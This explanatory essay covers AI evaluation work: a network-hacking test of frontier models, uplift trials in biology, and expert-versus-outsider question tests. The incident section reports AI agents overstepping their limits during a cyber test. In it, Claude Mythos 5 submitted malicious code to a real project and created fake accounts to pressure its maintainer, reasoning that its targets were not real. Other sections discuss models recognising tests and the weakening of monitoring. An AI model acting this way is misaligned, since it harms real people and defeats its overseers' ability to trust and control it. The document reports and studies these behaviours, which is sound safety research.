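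In earlier networks from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the designers had left a weak route for models to find, so they knew that the task was possible and what a solution looked like. Zero Energy had no such route. If every model had failed, the staff would have had to work out whether the network was secure, the models were weak or the test was broken. AISI describes an earlier cyber test that its staff had misconfigured, which made it impossible for any model to solve.

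This time two of the models succeeded.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would achieve them only about 5 percent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that, in every run, a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

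More runs could not have exposed this error, because each would have started from the same wrong place. Finding it takes someone who knows what an outsider should be able to reach and compares that with what the models could reach. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

The test can't show whether the models would go undetected in a real company, because Zero Energy had automatic defenses but no security team watching and responding. The network was also smaller than most, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. The models' safeguards were off, so the result doesn't reflect public use. Some news coverage compared the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months spent building the test, but Thesis9 points out that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to make one.

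AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model might do more with more time or better prompts. It says this even of GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. Because of the set-up error, though, the floor applies to a model that starts with some network access.

OpenAI, rather than AISI, sets the official risk level. OpenAI rates a model "Critical," its highest level for cybersecurity, if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch in November, and AISI says its results support the rating, particularly on the second condition.

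Someone still has to decide whether Zero Energy counts as a hardened target and whether the attacks were new. The head start makes this harder, because the condition requires a complete attack and the models may have skipped part of the break-in. AISI's view that the evidence is still sufficient is a professional judgment, and it is useful partly because OpenAI both wrote the condition and was the first to assess whether it had been met.

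### Investigating a model's misconduct

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had to find out why AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations during a routine cyber test with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers during the test on July 28, 2026. AISI had run the test 122 times on several models, and agents had taken unauthorized action in 10 of those runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

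The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found no real-world harm. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered test design before resuming most of them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

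If one run takes two hours to read, someone investigating such an incident would need about six weeks of full-time work to read 122 runs. The investigator also can't assume the model's explanations are true. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test as a simulation to find out why the model had attacked.

They studied the model's actions and reasoning, and asked it directly what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

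A casual reader might accept the model's claim that its target was only part of a test. Judging that claim requires knowing what a real software project looks like and which details of the scenario should have warned the model. The direct questions mattered because they showed that the model could often recognize the harm it went on to attempt.

Replaying a scenario with one detail changed can rule out explanations for a model's behavior. According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so an honest mistake about the target is a poor explanation. Such comparisons need many runs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the attack rate from 30 to 20 percent, researchers need about 290 replays of each version.

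### Models that suspect a test

A replay must not endanger anyone, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses scenarios in which a language model simulates the outside world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which none of the model's actions reached a real system. But a model that correctly suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently than it would in real use. One pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

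Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior in these cases on the grounds that the model knew nobody would get hurt. The July incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning about real people. Good behavior is harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well may be reliable or may have recognized the test. The AI Security Institute adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's methods might not catch this.

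Outside of testing, companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. A May 2026 AISI report, drawing on 25 expert interviews, warned that this monitoring could become less effective. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) followed up with results from AISI's tests of unreleased models. The researchers found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

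People still have to check the monitor. AISI's staff revised a monitor that looks for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating they had identified by hand, which served as gold questions. Suppose a monitor catches 40 of 50 such cases and then finds 200 in a larger collection, with no false alarms. The true number is probably about 250, but it could be higher because the cases people find by hand may be the obvious ones.

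AISI researchers carried out the misconduct investigation, so it doesn't measure how well novices would do. A fair test would give novices and specialists the same transcripts, including some with known misconduct and some that look suspicious but are harmless. Novices might do well at spotting a fake identity or a false statement about finished work, but they would probably find it harder to judge whether a technical excuse was valid. The test would also have to measure how much specialist time the novices' false alarms took up.

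### Questions that a web search doesn't answer

An older experiment, *GPQA* (2023), measured how well intelligent outsiders answer specialist questions. Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists write 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the same subject answered 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognized afterward. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

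The gap is larger than it would be for ordinary questions because the researchers deliberately collected questions that experts could answer and outsiders could not. The result shows that such questions exist, but it doesn't show that outsiders are this bad at science in general. Still, these are the questions for which an AI company most needs specialists.

Combining the outsiders' answers might not help much. If they can all find the answers to the same 12 percent of the questions and guess among four options on the rest, their average score is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34, as in the study. A vote among a thousand of them would still score about 34 percent, because the result would be random on the questions where everyone is guessing. The same crowd would have trouble checking a chatbot's answers to these questions.

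AI models have since overtaken both groups on these questions. OpenAI's o1 beat a group of experts on a very hard subset in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 the leading models scored above 90 percent on it. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports AISI's broader conclusion that models far surpassed doctoral-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology.

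This also makes a single expert a weaker check. Suppose a model is right 93 percent of the time and an expert 74 percent, with independent mistakes. When only one of them is right, it is the model about 82 percent of the time (0.93 × 0.26 = 0.242, compared with 0.07 × 0.74 = 0.052). An organizer who always sided with the expert would mark many correct answers wrong. For disputed answers, it would be better to ask the expert for reasons, consult a second specialist, or look for a calculation or experiment that settles the question.

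### Trials in which novices are the right participants

Uplift trials test what people can do with an AI model's help by comparing beginners who have a model with beginners who don't. A model's test score doesn't show this, because someone may ask the wrong question, misunderstand a correct answer or lack the manual skill to use it. Experts would be unsuitable participants because they may already know what the model would tell them.

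*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together simulated complex virology work. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the control group could use only the internet. The researchers preregistered their plan, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks.

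| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The first row compares 4 people out of 77 with 5 out of 76, so the trial could not measure the effect on completion precisely. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, which would nearly double the control group's rate.

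The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. It can't show what later models would do.

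Researchers found a much larger effect when novices worked on a computer instead of at a lab bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Both groups had internet access and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers also had results on four of the sets from experts who used only the internet. Novices with AI did better than these experts on three of the four.

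The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so some participants must have ignored good answers, made them worse, or failed to ask for them. Only a study with real novices can reveal this. A high score also need not reflect much understanding, since a participant who copied the model's answers would often have done better than one who thought about them.

The two studies differ in their tasks, participants and models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of laboratory work. Their results probably differed because the written problems mostly required information, which a model can supply, whereas the laboratory work also required practical skill. An organizer who had run only the written test might have greatly overestimated what the same people could do in a laboratory.

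Running such a trial still takes a lot of expertise. Specialists have to choose tasks that are safe but similar enough to the dangerous work to be informative. They supervise participants, decide what counts as success and grade the results without knowing who had access to AI. A statistician has to estimate beforehand how many people will succeed, because a trial in which only nine people finish leaves open whether AI helps. The participants contribute their ordinary behavior, including their mistakes. If a supervisor corrected those mistakes, the trial would measure the supervisor's help as well as the model's.

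The organizers must also decide which kind of novice to test. A biology student and an accountant may both lack professional training in virology, but the student has probably used a pipette. A trial with students could overstate what an accountant would achieve and understate what a determined person could learn over a year. Participants who are paid the same whether or not they succeed may also give up sooner than someone with a strong motive.

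### Why an open call is too risky

A trial with dangerous material can't recruit by open call, even though it needs people without expertise. A larger crowd is more likely to find what it is searching for, but for the same reason it is more likely to include someone who would misuse what they learn. If one person in 10,000 intends to do so, a crowd of 3,000 has a 26 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.26). For a group of 150, the chance is 1.5 percent. The risk from an open call could be higher, because people with bad intentions have more reason to apply.

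Participants may also use models without their usual safeguards, and a laboratory trial gives them practice and equipment. Private bug bounties vet applicants for similar reasons, but they usually also select for expertise. An uplift trial has to screen for trustworthiness while still admitting beginners, so it cannot choose people by their professional record. The screening could make participants more careful or better educated than the people the trial is meant to represent.

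The written study shows that ordinary safeguards are not enough, since almost 90 percent of its participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses from the models. Organizers can reduce the danger by using harmless substitute tasks, keeping the work in a supervised laboratory and giving each person access only to what their task requires. They may also need to withhold details of the tasks when they publish, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a substitute was realistic or a grade was fair. Independent specialists can review the withheld details privately, but the public has to rely on the specialists' judgment.
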